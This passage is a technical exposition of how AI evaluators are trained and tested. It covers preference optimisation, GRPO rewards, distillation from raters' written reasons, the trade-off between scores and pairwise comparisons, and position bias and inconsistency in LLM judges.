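Another limit of supervised fine-tuning is that the model sees only evaluations to imitate and none to avoid. Good and bad evaluations of the same pair often share most of their wording, so raising the probability of one can raise the probability of the other. *Selecting a training objective for an AI evaluator* (Andrei, 2024) reports a small experiment at Atla, a vendor of AI evaluators, in which supervised fine-tuning made both accurate and inaccurate judgements more likely. When the loss also used the inaccurate judgements as negative examples, the probabilities of the two diverged.

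Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of evaluations, one good and one bad. In SFR-Judge, an evaluation is good if its verdict matches the label. DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference. For each evaluation, it computes how much more probable the text has become:

gain = log p(evaluation | model) − log p(evaluation | reference)

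The loss has the Bradley-Terry form, with these gains as the rewards:

loss = −log σ(β × (gain of good evaluation − gain of bad evaluation))

The constant β controls how readily the model may move away from the reference. At the start, both gains are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the good evaluation from −120 to −112 and lowers that of the bad one from −118 to −120. The gains are now 8 and −2. With β at 0.1, the number inside the sigmoid is 1 and the loss is 0.31.

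The loss depends only on the difference between the gains, so it can also fall when both evaluations become less probable, as long as the bad one's probability drops faster. Wang and colleagues therefore added the ordinary supervised loss on the good evaluation, divided by the length of the text. They argued that an evaluation with the right verdict is close to ideal, so the model should learn to produce it as well as to prefer it.

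Besides full evaluations and verdicts alone, the training data include pairs that reverse the task (15% of the total). The model receives an evaluation and must reconstruct the answers it describes, with the real answers as the good example and a weaker model's guess as the bad one. On the seven sets of comparisons, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model averaged 71.3%, supervised fine-tuning alone raised this to 73.2%, and the full method reached 80.9%. Leaving out the reconstruction task lowered the average by only 0.6 points. For six of the seven sets, the researchers ran the judge with the answers in both orders and reported the better result, so the averages are somewhat inflated.

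### Rewarding the right verdict

SFR-Judge uses DPO to train on a fixed set of good and bad evaluations generated by another model. In reinforcement learning, the autorater instead writes new evaluations as it trains, and receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. The explanation has no target text, so the model can adopt any reasoning that leads to correct verdicts.

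The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each training item, the model writes a group of evaluations, and GRPO compares each one with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose the model judges the JavaScript pair eight times and prefers Response 1, the raters' choice, six times. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct judgement therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.43, or about 0.58, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.75) / 0.43, or about −1.73. The update makes the tokens of the correct evaluations more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these advantages. Each wrong judgement counts three times as much as a correct one because there are a third as many of them.

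If all eight judgements are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the item. In a related setup, Zhang and colleagues found that training only on items with mixed results gave a correlation of 0.672, compared with 0.655 when they kept every item.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters as judges. The 22,000 training pairs contain no human ratings. For 17,000 chat prompts, the worse answer was a reply to an altered version of the request, and for 5,000 mathematics problems it was a solution with the wrong result. An earlier judge, EvalPlanner, was trained on the same data with two rounds of DPO, so the comparison is fairly direct. On the PPE benchmark, J1 scored 59.8% against EvalPlanner's 54.1% at 8 billion parameters, and 69.6% against 67.9% at 70 billion.

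On the half of PPE made up of pairs where one answer is objectively correct, J1 training raised the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 65.7% to 72.9%. On the other half, which uses human votes from Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose only from 65.9% to 66.3%. The training labels were based on whether a response followed the request and got the math right, so they probably did little to help a model of this size predict which answers Chatbot Arena users prefer. The smaller model improved more on the human votes, from 56.4% to 60.3%.

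J1 also uses the reward to reduce position bias. The model judges each pair in both orders and earns the reward only if both verdicts are correct. On the objective half of PPE, this cut the share of verdicts that changed with the order from 36.8% to 28.7% for the smaller model. Simply training on both orders had made no difference on that test.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version that scores one answer at a time, from 0 to 10, using the same pairs. It is rewarded for giving the better answer the higher score. Because it scores each answer separately, the order of the answers cannot affect the result, but 9.4% of pairs ended in ties. This version ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly, and breaking ties at random would raise that to about 58.5%. The versions that read both answers together got between 58% and 59% right in any single order, so separate scoring did not make the judge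 better at finding the right answer.

A reward for exact matches has the same defect on scores as token cross-entropy, since a 4 and a 1 both earn nothing when the label is 5. REAL, a successor to both TRACT and J1, uses the expected score again:

reward = −(expected score − y)² + λ log p(y)

Here λ sets the weight of the second term. REAL uses the squared error of the expected score, rather than of the digit the model writes, because a well-trained model often writes the right digit in every sample. Suppose the label is 5 and two explanations both lead the model to write "5". After the first, the model puts 0.9 probability on "5" and 0.1 on "4". After the second, it puts 0.8 on "5" and 0.2 on "4". A reward based on the written digit would be the same for both, but the squared error of the expected score is 0.01 for the first and 0.04 for the second, so REAL gives the first a higher reward.

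This reward depends on the model's own probabilities, so the update has two parts. One makes explanations with high rewards more likely, as in GRPO, and the other adjusts the probabilities of the digits directly, as in TRACT. Zhang and colleagues started from a TRACT model based on Mistral-7B and raised its average correlation from 0.632 to 0.679. Reinforcement learning reached 0.641 with a reward for exact matches and 0.634 with a reward based on the squared error of the written digit. Zhang and colleagues' gains came on three sets of answers from outside the training source, and the correlation on the set from the same source fell from 0.939 to 0.932. They trained on the same GPT-4 scores as TRACT.

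### Learning from the raters' reasons

Rewarding only the verdict gives every token in an evaluation the same credit. If the autorater names the wrong criterion and misreads an answer but still picks the right winner, training makes those errors more likely along with the verdict. This matters most when the verdict depends on the choice of criterion, such as when both replies are correct but one is friendlier. Training only on verdicts also leaves out the written reasons that raters give in datasets such as HelpSteer3-Preference.

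In September 2026, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, introduced a way to use these reasons. The same model plays two parts. As the student, it reads the prompt and both answers and writes an evaluation. As the teacher, it reads the rater's reason as well, and then goes through the student's text. At each position, the method compares the probabilities that student and teacher give to the possible next tokens, and trains the student to match the teacher:

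loss at one position = sum over tokens of p_student × log(p_student / p_teacher)

This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The student is trained without the reason, so the finished autorater does not need one.

As the researchers hoped, much of the loss falls on the words that name and define criteria. In 102 evaluations from the larger of their two models, these words made up 16.7% of the tokens but 44.4% of the total loss. In one case, a rater had written that an answer "correctly includes" something. The teacher put a probability of 0.97 on "Correctness" as the criterion to list, while the student gave no criterion a high probability. In another, about a story, the student gave "Originality" a fairly high probability. The rater had stressed verifiable facts, and the teacher spread its probability over alternatives such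 as "Correctness" and "Fidelity".

Hong and colleagues suspected that cases like "Correctness" teach the model to memorise one phrase, while cases like the story leave several suitable criteria possible. To tell these cases apart, they measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when one token gets nearly all of it. They ranked the positions in each evaluation by how much the reason had lowered the entropy, ignored the 70% with the largest drops, and trained on the remaining 30%.

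They compared this with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, on the same data and starting models. For the larger model, Qwen3-30B, accuracy in percent was as follows:

| Test | Dr. GRPO, verdict only | Reasons, all positions | Reasons, 30% of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 74.1 | 76.7 | 80.5 |
| Factuality (RewardBench 2) | 71.8 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
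| Focus (RewardBench 2) | 80.0 | 86.3 | 85.7 |
| Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 87.4 | 81.4 | 84.2 |
| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 92.4 | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| Average of both benchmarks | 80.31 | 80.17 | 82.50 |

At this size, the reasons brought no overall gain without selecting positions. They improved judging of chat and factuality but worsened judging of mathematics and safety by about as much. With selection, the average was 2.2 points higher than with Dr. GRPO. A smaller, 4-billion-parameter model improved either way, from 76.14% to 77.70% with reasons at all positions and to 79.04% with reasons at selected positions.

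The explanation about memorising phrases is less certain than the gain. Several checks support the explanation. Keeping a random 30% of positions gave 79.55%, and keeping the 30% where the reason lowered entropy most gave 79.23%. But ignoring 30% or 50% of positions added only about half a point, and nearly all of the improvement appeared at 70%, the highest fraction tested. Dr. GRPO and the new method also used different learning rates and numbers of evaluations per item, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the reasons.

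In a more practical test, each judge picked the best of eight pieces of creative writing through a knockout tournament. The winners picked by the judge trained with the new method beat reference texts 63.2% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the judge trained with Dr. GRPO. Claude Sonnet 5 decided whether the winners beat the reference texts, so the result shows agreement with another model and only indirectly with readers.

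Hong and colleagues found that about 35% of the rows left after filtering HelpSteer3-Preference were exact duplicates, and that 918 of the roughly 1,553 distinct validation examples also appeared in the training set. They removed both the duplicates and the overlap. Without these removals, the validation score of a model trained on the published data partly reflects memorization.

The raters' short comments worked better than longer reasons written by a model. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 write a detailed list of criteria for every example, about 7.7 times as long as the raters' comments. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 79.04% with the comments and 77.65% with the lists, possibly because the lists included criteria the raters hadn't used in their decisions. The method still depends on what the raters wrote. In the JavaScript record, the rater wrongly complained that Response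 1 fails to reverse the words, and a teacher given that comment will steer the student towards the same mistake.

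## Why ask raters which answer is better instead of how good each one is?

Researchers who evaluate generated text have mostly asked raters for scores. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites a count in which 82 of 147 studies used Likert scales, where a rater picks a point in a short range such as 1 to 5. Reward models usually learn from comparisons instead. The main argument for comparisons is that people use the same scale differently.

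### Strict and lenient raters

Suppose that, of the earlier answers about boiling an egg, B deserves a 4 and A deserves a 3. A lenient rater who adds a point to everything gives A a 4, and a strict rater who takes a point off everything gives B a 3. The worse answer gets the higher score, although either rater would have put B ahead if they had scored both.

A simple model describes the problem:

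score = quality + rater's offset + noise

A rater's offset is the same for every answer they score, but it differs between raters. The noise varies from score to score. Suppose the offsets have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.25. If two raters score one answer each, the difference between their scores contains two offsets and two noise terms. These terms are independent, so their variances add, and the difference has a variance of 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25, or 2.5. If one rater scores both answers, the offset cancels and the variance is 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.5.

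If the errors follow a normal distribution and B is one point better than A, two raters who each score one answer will put B ahead 74% of the time, and a single rater who judges both will do so 92% of the time. Matching the single rater's variance of 0.5 with separate raters would require averaging five such pairs of scores.

This gain comes from having one rater judge both answers, and it doesn't require the rater to choose between them. If each rater has scored many answers, a developer can also recover part of the gain afterwards by standardising the scores, which means subtracting each rater's average and dividing by the spread of that rater's scores. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, had 16 university students score translations from 1 to 5. Standardising the scores raised Krippendorff's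 alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, from 0.231 to 0.282.

Standardising works less well if a rater's offset drifts. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked people to score words and short phrases from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive), and showed them 180 of the items twice, between a few minutes and a few days apart. In 37% of cases, the same person gave a different score the second time, more often after longer gaps. A drifting offset cancels only if the rater scores both answers at about the same time, which is a reason to show them side by side.

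### Don't scores contain more information?

Scores might seem safer to collect than comparisons, because a developer can turn scores into comparisons but can't turn comparisons into scores. The data processing inequality, a result from information theory, implies that processing data cannot add information about the thing measured. By this reasoning, scores would always be at least as useful as comparisons.

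The model above supports this objection when both scores come from one rater. If two answers are nearly equal in quality, knowing only which score is higher preserves 2/π, or about 64%, of the statistical information in the difference between the scores. But when the two scores in each pair come from different raters, one rater's choice between the answers gives about as much information as three pairs of scores.

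The inequality also applies only to comparisons computed from the scores. People who choose directly may not score both answers in their heads and subtract, so their choices could be less noisy than their scores.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The researchers randomly assigned each task's 100 participants to a scoring or a comparing version. In one task, participants either estimated the distance between two cities in miles or said which of two pairs of cities was farther apart. The researchers turned each person's scores into comparisons by comparing successive answers, and counted a tie as half an error. Two tasks, rating advertising taglines and rating the relevance of images to a search, had no correct answers, so for these "error"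 means how often participants disagreed with one another.

In the 2014 results, people made errors on 17% of city distances when comparing and 46% when scoring. For taglines, the figures were 29% and 31%. The researchers later revised several of these numbers in Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, and the journal version, *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, has the same revised figures. In this table, the figure for comparing comes first in each cell:

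| Task | Error, 2014 | Error, revised | Median time, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 144 s |
| Relevance of an image | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s |
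| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 s / 525 s |
| Quality of a tagline | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s |

After the revision, comparing has a large advantage over scoring only for circles and piano notes. Its advantage for city distances shrank from 29 points to 3. Scoring is slightly ahead for taglines, probably the task most like judging a chatbot's answer.

These experiments leave out the main benefit of comparisons, which is that they cancel any constant offset in a rater's scores. The researchers compared each person's scores only with that person's other scores, which already removed the offset. The table therefore shows how much asking raters to choose between items adds when the same person judges both, and for most tasks it adds little.

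The comparing version presented the same questions in pairs, so if each question appeared once, participants gave half as many answers. They took roughly half as long for circles, notes and ages, so each answer would have taken about the same time in both versions.

### When does comparing give the smaller error?

A comparison may be less noisy than a score, but it gives only one bit of information. Shah and colleagues therefore asked which format gives better estimates of quality after pooling many judgements. For comparisons they used a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. Suppose that *d* answers have qualities *w*, all between −B and B. A rater who compares answers *i* and *j* chooses *i* if

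w_i − w_j + ε > 0

where ε is normally distributed noise with variance σ_o². The probability of choosing *i* is therefore Φ((w_i − w_j)/σ_o), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a normal curve in place of the logistic one. A score, in turn, is the quality of one answer plus normal noise with variance σ_c².

Now suppose that raters make *n* judgements, spread evenly over the answers or over all possible pairs. The theorem concerns the average squared error per answer, using the best estimation method and assuming the least favourable set of qualities. If *n* is large enough, then

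scoring: error = σ_c² × d/n

comparing: 0.0008κ × σ_o² × d/n ≤ error ≤ (5/κ²) × σ_o² × d/n

with κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) × (1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)). Since 2B is the largest possible gap in quality, κ is the chance that the better answer wins across such a gap, multiplied by the chance that it loses.

Doubling the number of judgements halves the error of scoring and halves both bounds on the error of comparing. The factor d/n is the same in both formats, so the better choice depends on the noise and the range of qualities, not on the number of answers or judgements. Comparing is certain to have the smaller error if 5σ_o²/κ² < σ_c², and scoring is certain to have the smaller error if σ_c² < 0.0008κσ_o².

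The theorem does not determine which method is better when neither condition holds. Because κ cannot exceed 1/4, the upper bound for comparing is always at least 400,000 times the lower bound. In the most favourable case, the theorem guarantees that comparing beats scoring only if scores have more than 80 times the noise variance of comparisons. If B and σ_o are both 1, the required ratio is about 10,000. In the example of strict and lenient raters, a score from a new rater each time has a variance of 1.25 and a comparison has 0.5, so the ratio is 2.5, far too low for the guarantee. The 2015 version acknowledges that finding the exact boundary would require tighter constants.

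Shah and colleagues suggest using a small pilot on items with known answers to estimate the noise, and then choosing a format. That is sensible, but the theorem is too loose to establish how much less noisy comparisons need to be.

They also pooled the answers of five randomly chosen people, 100 times for each of three tasks. The average squared error was lower with comparisons than with scores for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508) and city distances (0.168 against 0.330), but slightly higher for spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350). Comparisons ranked items more accurately on all three tasks. For city distances, Kendall's tau was 0.547 with comparisons and 0.085 with scores. But the 2015 version repeats these pooled figures alongside the revised 20% error for scoring distances. Scores that put 80% of pairs in the right order would normally give a tau of around 0.6, so the 0.085 probably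 reflects the older data.

### What happens with generated text?

In studies of machine-written text, comparing has a smaller and less consistent advantage over scoring. Kreutzer and colleagues had 14 other students compare the same translations in pairs. Agreement between these students (alpha) was 0.239, compared with 0.231 for raw scores and 0.282 for standardised scores. The students who compared translations were more consistent with their own earlier judgements than those who scored them (0.509 against 0.401), but with so few raters this difference was not statistically significant.

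A more recent experiment separates choosing from seeing both texts. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge translations in three ways. The same three people judged each passage every time, so differences in strictness cannot explain the results. Alpha measures how far they agreed on which translation was better:

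| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Mark errors in one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Mark errors with both translations in view | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Choose the better translation, or a tie | 0.238 | 0.240 |

Marking errors side by side worked best, and choosing alone was only slightly better than marking errors separately. Marking side by side helps partly because people overlook errors. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked it in the same place in both only 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately, but 68% if they saw them together. An error marked in one translation and missed in the other makes their scores differ even though both contain it. Song and colleagues estimate that choosing costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time.

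Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, also combined scoring with comparing. Crowd workers judged sentences that three systems had written from structured data. When workers used a six-point scale, the reliability of their overall quality ratings, measured by intraclass correlation (maximum 1), was 0.41. It rose to 0.60 when they scored each sentence relative to a reference sentence with a fixed score, giving twice the number to a sentence that seemed twice as good. With RankME, which adds a ranking of all the systems' sentences, it reached 0.68. Most of the gain therefore came without ranking. The result also depended on asking about one quality at a time. When workers judged naturalness, informativeness and overall quality together, reliability for overall quality was only 0.10 with RankME, compared with 0.22 for scoring against a reference.

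Best-worst scaling looks stronger, but the evidence comes from much shorter texts. A rater sees four items and picks the best and the worst, which settles five of the six possible comparisons. Kiritchenko and Mohammad collected the same number of judgements on 3,207 words and phrases with this method and with the nine-point scale. When they split each method's judgements in half at random, the rankings from the two halves correlated at 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for scores. Best-worst scaling needed only 30% as many judgements to reach 0.95. Its advantage was largest for positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlations were 0.79 and 0.17. Comparing may therefore help most with items that are hard to score, although four long answers are much harder to keep in mind than four phrases.

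Whether ranking is more reliable can also depend on the criterion. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) found ranking more reliable than Likert scores for the coherence of summaries, but not for repetition. The researchers suspect that many summaries had similarly little repetition and that raters, who could not record ties, ranked them partly arbitrarily.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both scores from 1 to 7 and direct choices for a chat model's answers. The scores implied a different preference from the direct choice in 58% of 500 pairs. Ties can explain some of this, because two answers that both score 6 count as equal even if the rater would prefer one of them. But raters also seem to have used different criteria, giving higher scores to answers that packed in more information but preferring the more accurate answer when choosing. If so,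 the two formats measure partly different preferences, and higher agreement among raters cannot show which format is closer to what users want.

### What comparisons cost

Comparisons do not measure how good either answer is, so even a tie can mean that both are good or that both are bad. If a new model wins 60% of comparisons with an old one, a developer still does not know whether either is good enough to release. Kreutzer and colleagues also report that their raters found it hard to compare translations that were similarly bad.

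To compare two 400-word answers, a rater has to read 800 words for one choice, and could then score both in a few more seconds. Comparing has saved time in some studies. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) cites a 2007 translation study in which raters took longer to give Likert scores than to rank, and also agreed less. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), which tested computer-generated gestures instead of text, people finished each page about six seconds faster when comparing. With long answers, reading takes most of the time, so the saving is likely to be proportionally smaller. Comparing every pair also requires many more judgements as the number of systems grows.

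A developer can avoid some of these problems by showing one rater both answers and asking for a score for each. This cancels the rater's offset and also records how good the rater thinks each answer is and how far apart they are. The translation and RankME results suggest that this method can be at least as reliable as a plain choice if the rater has something specific to judge, such as errors to mark or a single quality to score. If the budget allows only a choice, the developer can add a "both are bad" option at almost no extra cost.

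## Are comparisons also better for the model that judges?

Comparisons help with human raters mainly because people differ in strictness, and a rater's strictness cancels out when the same person judges both answers. An autorater applies the same weights to every answer, so it has no such differences to cancel out. Comparisons might still suit it for other reasons. The developer chooses both the format of the ratings used in training and the format of the autorater's judgments, and the two can differ, as they do in most reward models.

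### Training on scores or on comparisons

Most datasets contain only one kind of rating. If a model trained on one dataset's scores beats a model trained on another's comparisons, the difference may be due to the rating format, the prompts, the answers or the raters. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in HelpSteer2-Preference by collecting both kinds of rating for the same answers. Each rater read a prompt with two answers and scored each one on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other attributes. The rater then compared the two answers on the scale also used in HelpSteer3-Preference, which runs from "slightly better" to "much better" in each direction and has no tie.

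The two kinds of rating mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the graded preferences and the differences in helpfulness scores. But when two answers had the same helpfulness score, the raters' combined preference still favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases. The comparisons therefore recorded differences that the five-point scale missed.

To find out whether a model learns more from one format, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on these ratings in several ways. They tested the results on RewardBench, which asks for the better answer in 2,985 pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent, overall and for two of the benchmark's four categories:

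| Training | How the model reads the answers | Overall | Difficult chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted) | Both together | 84.0 | 70.2 | 86.0 |
| Regression on helpfulness scores | One at a time | 93.0 | 84.2 | 95.8 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | One at a time | 91.5 | 80.3 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, multiplied by strength of preference | One at a time | 92.7 | 83.5 | 96.0 |
| Regression, then Bradley-Terry with the multiplier | One at a time | 93.7 | 85.7 | 96.7 |
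| Verdict only, as text | Both together | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| Written justification and verdict | Both together | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |

Neither format is clearly better. Regression on scores leads the better version of Bradley-Terry by 0.3 points, but the sampling error of each figure is about half a point on a test of this size. Plain Bradley-Terry does worse, probably because it ignores how strongly the raters preferred the winner. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in the ratings.

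Training on both scores and preferences worked best. The extra training alone does not explain the gain, because plain Bradley-Terry training starting from the same regression model reached only 92.7, slightly below the regression model itself. The scores and preferences therefore seem to contain partly different information.

The experiment's design favored scores, however. Each rater saw both answers before scoring either, so a strict rater was strict with both. Scores from different people who each saw only one answer would contain more noise, and a model trained on them might do worse than one trained on comparisons. Developers also can't count on getting the benefits of comparisons by deriving them from scores. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that such comparisons were relatively poor training data for Bradley-Terry models.

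The table also contains some evidence on whether models judge better by comparing answers. The verdict-only model and the plain Bradley-Terry model learned from the same preferences with nearly the same form of loss, but the verdict-only model, which reads both answers together, scored 1.5 points lower. Wang and colleagues suspect that comparing is harder because the model has to assess each answer and then work out which assessment is higher. Adding written justifications lowered accuracy on reasoning by another six points, although it raised accuracy on difficult chat, the category most like the training data. The training set had fewer than 7,000 pairs, so a larger or more structured set of justifications could change this result.

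### Judging answers separately or together

Experiments with prompted judges give a stronger reason to score answers separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters as judges on pairs of answers to chat questions. After each verdict, another model rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering style without changing its facts, and the judge gave a new verdict. The rewriting reversed about 35% of verdicts when the judges compared the answers directly, but about 9% when they scored each answer from 1 to 7 and the higher score won. The difference was similar for small and large models and for all three styles.

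Some of those reversals may have been reasonable, since a more confident answer to an open question can be a better one. Tripathi and colleagues ran a second experiment in which that explanation is less plausible. They used requests with three formatting rules that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and told the judges to consider only those rules. When both answers followed every rule, judges that compared them directly declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt offered that option. When judges scored the answers separately, the scores were equal 85% to 93% of the time.

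Equal scores on this test don't show that a judge can tell good answers from bad ones. They are easy to get on a short scale, and a judge that gave every answer a 7 would get a perfect result, with verdicts that never changed after a rewrite. But when one answer broke some of the rules, both scoring and direct comparison usually identified the better one. After an assertive rewrite of the worse answer, direct comparison became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two rules, while scoring remained about as accurate.

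The effect can change a leaderboard. Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive, then ranked all the chatbots again. The three climbed considerably when judges compared answers directly, and less when judges scored each answer separately.

These judges were general-purpose chat models not fine-tuned for judging, so the 35% and 9% may not hold for an autorater. Fine-tuning on human ratings could teach a model to ignore an assertive tone, or to reward it if the raters liked it. Some evidence suggests that fine-tuned judges also respond to irrelevant features. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave judges a right and a wrong answer to exam questions, one in English and one in another language. When the question was not in English, M-Prometheus-14B, a fine-tuned multilingual judge, almost always favoured the answer in the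 question's language. Zhou and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which judges gave lower scores to answers in less widely used languages, so scoring answers separately does not remove every such bias.

A developer who needs a direct comparison can have the judge analyse each answer alone first. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this method, called PrePair, with 11 prompted open models. On pairs designed to mislead a judge, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 71.5%. Average accuracy over five test sets rose only from 72.3% to 74.0%, because accuracy fell by one or two points on three of the others. The method therefore seems most useful when the answer with the more appealing style is the worse one.

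Switching formats can also change the verdict when nobody has tampered with the answers. Yang and colleagues had eight models judge the same items in both formats, and each model's separate scores agreed with its direct comparison on only 46% to 61% of items. For FairJudge, they added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards matching verdicts across the two formats. The finished judge's verdicts matched on 65.5% of items, compared with 60.6% for the model it started from. An autorater's agreement with human raters in one format is therefore weak evidence of how well it would agree with them in the other.

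### Cycles and the order of the answers

A judge that reads two answers together can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens when a prompted judge compares three models' answers to the same instruction. GPT-4-Turbo gave inconsistent verdicts for 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models were about equally good. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did so for 21% to 23%. Deciding each of the three comparisons by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible results are cycles, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance on this measure.

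Much of the problem comes from position bias. For more than 96% of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts depended on which answer came first. GPT-4-Turbo was far more stable, but it still produced cycles on some instructions where all three of its verdicts stayed the same in both orders. Xu and colleagues suggest that when the answers are close, the judge's verdicts depend on different qualities in different comparisons.

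The usual remedy is to run the judge in both orders and average its preferences. Compared with choosing one order at random, this cut GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistent verdicts by 17% to 44% but slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Averaging two opposite verdicts often leaves a preference near 50%, and small errors then decide which answer wins.

Changing the prompt helped less. A checklist of criteria reduced cycles slightly. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict reduced position bias but made cycles more common, and allowing ties made both problems worse.

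Human comparisons may contain a position effect too. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They also gave the second answer higher helpfulness scores by a similar margin. The order may have influenced both kinds of rating, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Swap augmentation removes the imbalance from the training data, and it raised the overall accuracy of Wang and colleagues' justification model from 86.8% to 88.1%.

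Cycles on single instructions largely disappear in averages over many instructions. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the average win rates of 20 models, though the sizes of the win rates were still slightly inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were evenly matched, so they should have beaten Claude 3 Opus equally often, but GPT-4-Turbo beat it 72% of the time and GPT-4o 68%.

Small inconsistencies like this matter for leaderboards such as AlpacaEval, which compare every model with one fixed opponent. When Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models in turn as the fixed opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same rank. Comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results raised Kendall's correlation with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena from 82.1% to 86.3%, after adjusting for answer length in both cases.

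Comparing 20 models in all possible pairs takes 190 match-ups instead of 19. Xu and colleagues therefore propose a method, similar to a Swiss chess tournament, that matches each new model with opponents near its current estimated strength. Placing a model on a leaderboard of 20 then takes five match-ups instead of 19, with almost no loss of accuracy.

A reward model needs none of these remedies, although its ranking can still be wrong if, for example, it favours long answers every time.

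### Adding comparisons to the training of a scoring autorater

Some autoraters have to judge a single answer with no other to compare it to. For example, a company might use one to check each of a customer-service agent's replies before sending it. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether comparisons can still help train such a model.

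Their method starts with answers labelled "yes" or "no" on one criterion. For example, the earlier answer C, which says a firm-yolked egg takes three minutes, would be labelled "no" for correctness. A language model writes a counterpart that should get the opposite label, such as "Ten minutes", and changes as little else as possible. Another model compares the two answers in both orders, and the pair enters the training data only if both verdicts match the intended labels. The autorater trains on both the original labelled answers and the new pairs, but in use it judges only one answer at a time.

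The pairs are meant to show the model which difference decides the label. The two answers in the egg pair differ only in the time, whereas in ordinary pointwise data, a correct answer about eggs and a wrong one about tax law differ in topic, length and tone as well as in correctness.

Zangooei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, separately on six criteria, including hallucination, criminal content and whether a text reads as if AI wrote it. They measured macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each label and then averages over the two labels. The results, averaged over the six criteria, were:

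| Training | Macro-F1 when judging one answer |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 |
| Single answers only | 87.9 |
| Merger of the two models above | 86.6 |
| Single answers and pairs together | 90.4 |

Training on pairs alone was almost useless for judging single answers. A model can learn that one answer is more accurate than another without learning how accurate an answer must be to deserve a "yes". Bradley-Terry rewards have the same weakness because they have no natural zero. But pairs did help a model that also learned from single answers, most for hallucination (4.7 points) and least for safety (0.9).

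It is less clear that the comparison itself caused the gain. Joint training used nearly twice as many examples as training on single answers, and those examples included new answers written by a large model. No experiment added these new answers as ordinary "yes" and "no" examples, which would have shown whether pairing them matters. Zangooei and colleagues also trained only one model per condition for each criterion, so the small differences could partly reflect chance in training.

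The 3.3-point gain on correctness could also be inflated, because the same question can appear in the training set with its wrong answer and in the test set with its right one. The counterpart written for the wrong answer is a right answer, which may closely resemble the one in the test set.

The labels were not human preference ratings either. Most came from annotations in public datasets, the correctness labels came from how the dataset was built, and the labels for whether a text sounded AI-written came from a vote by five language models.

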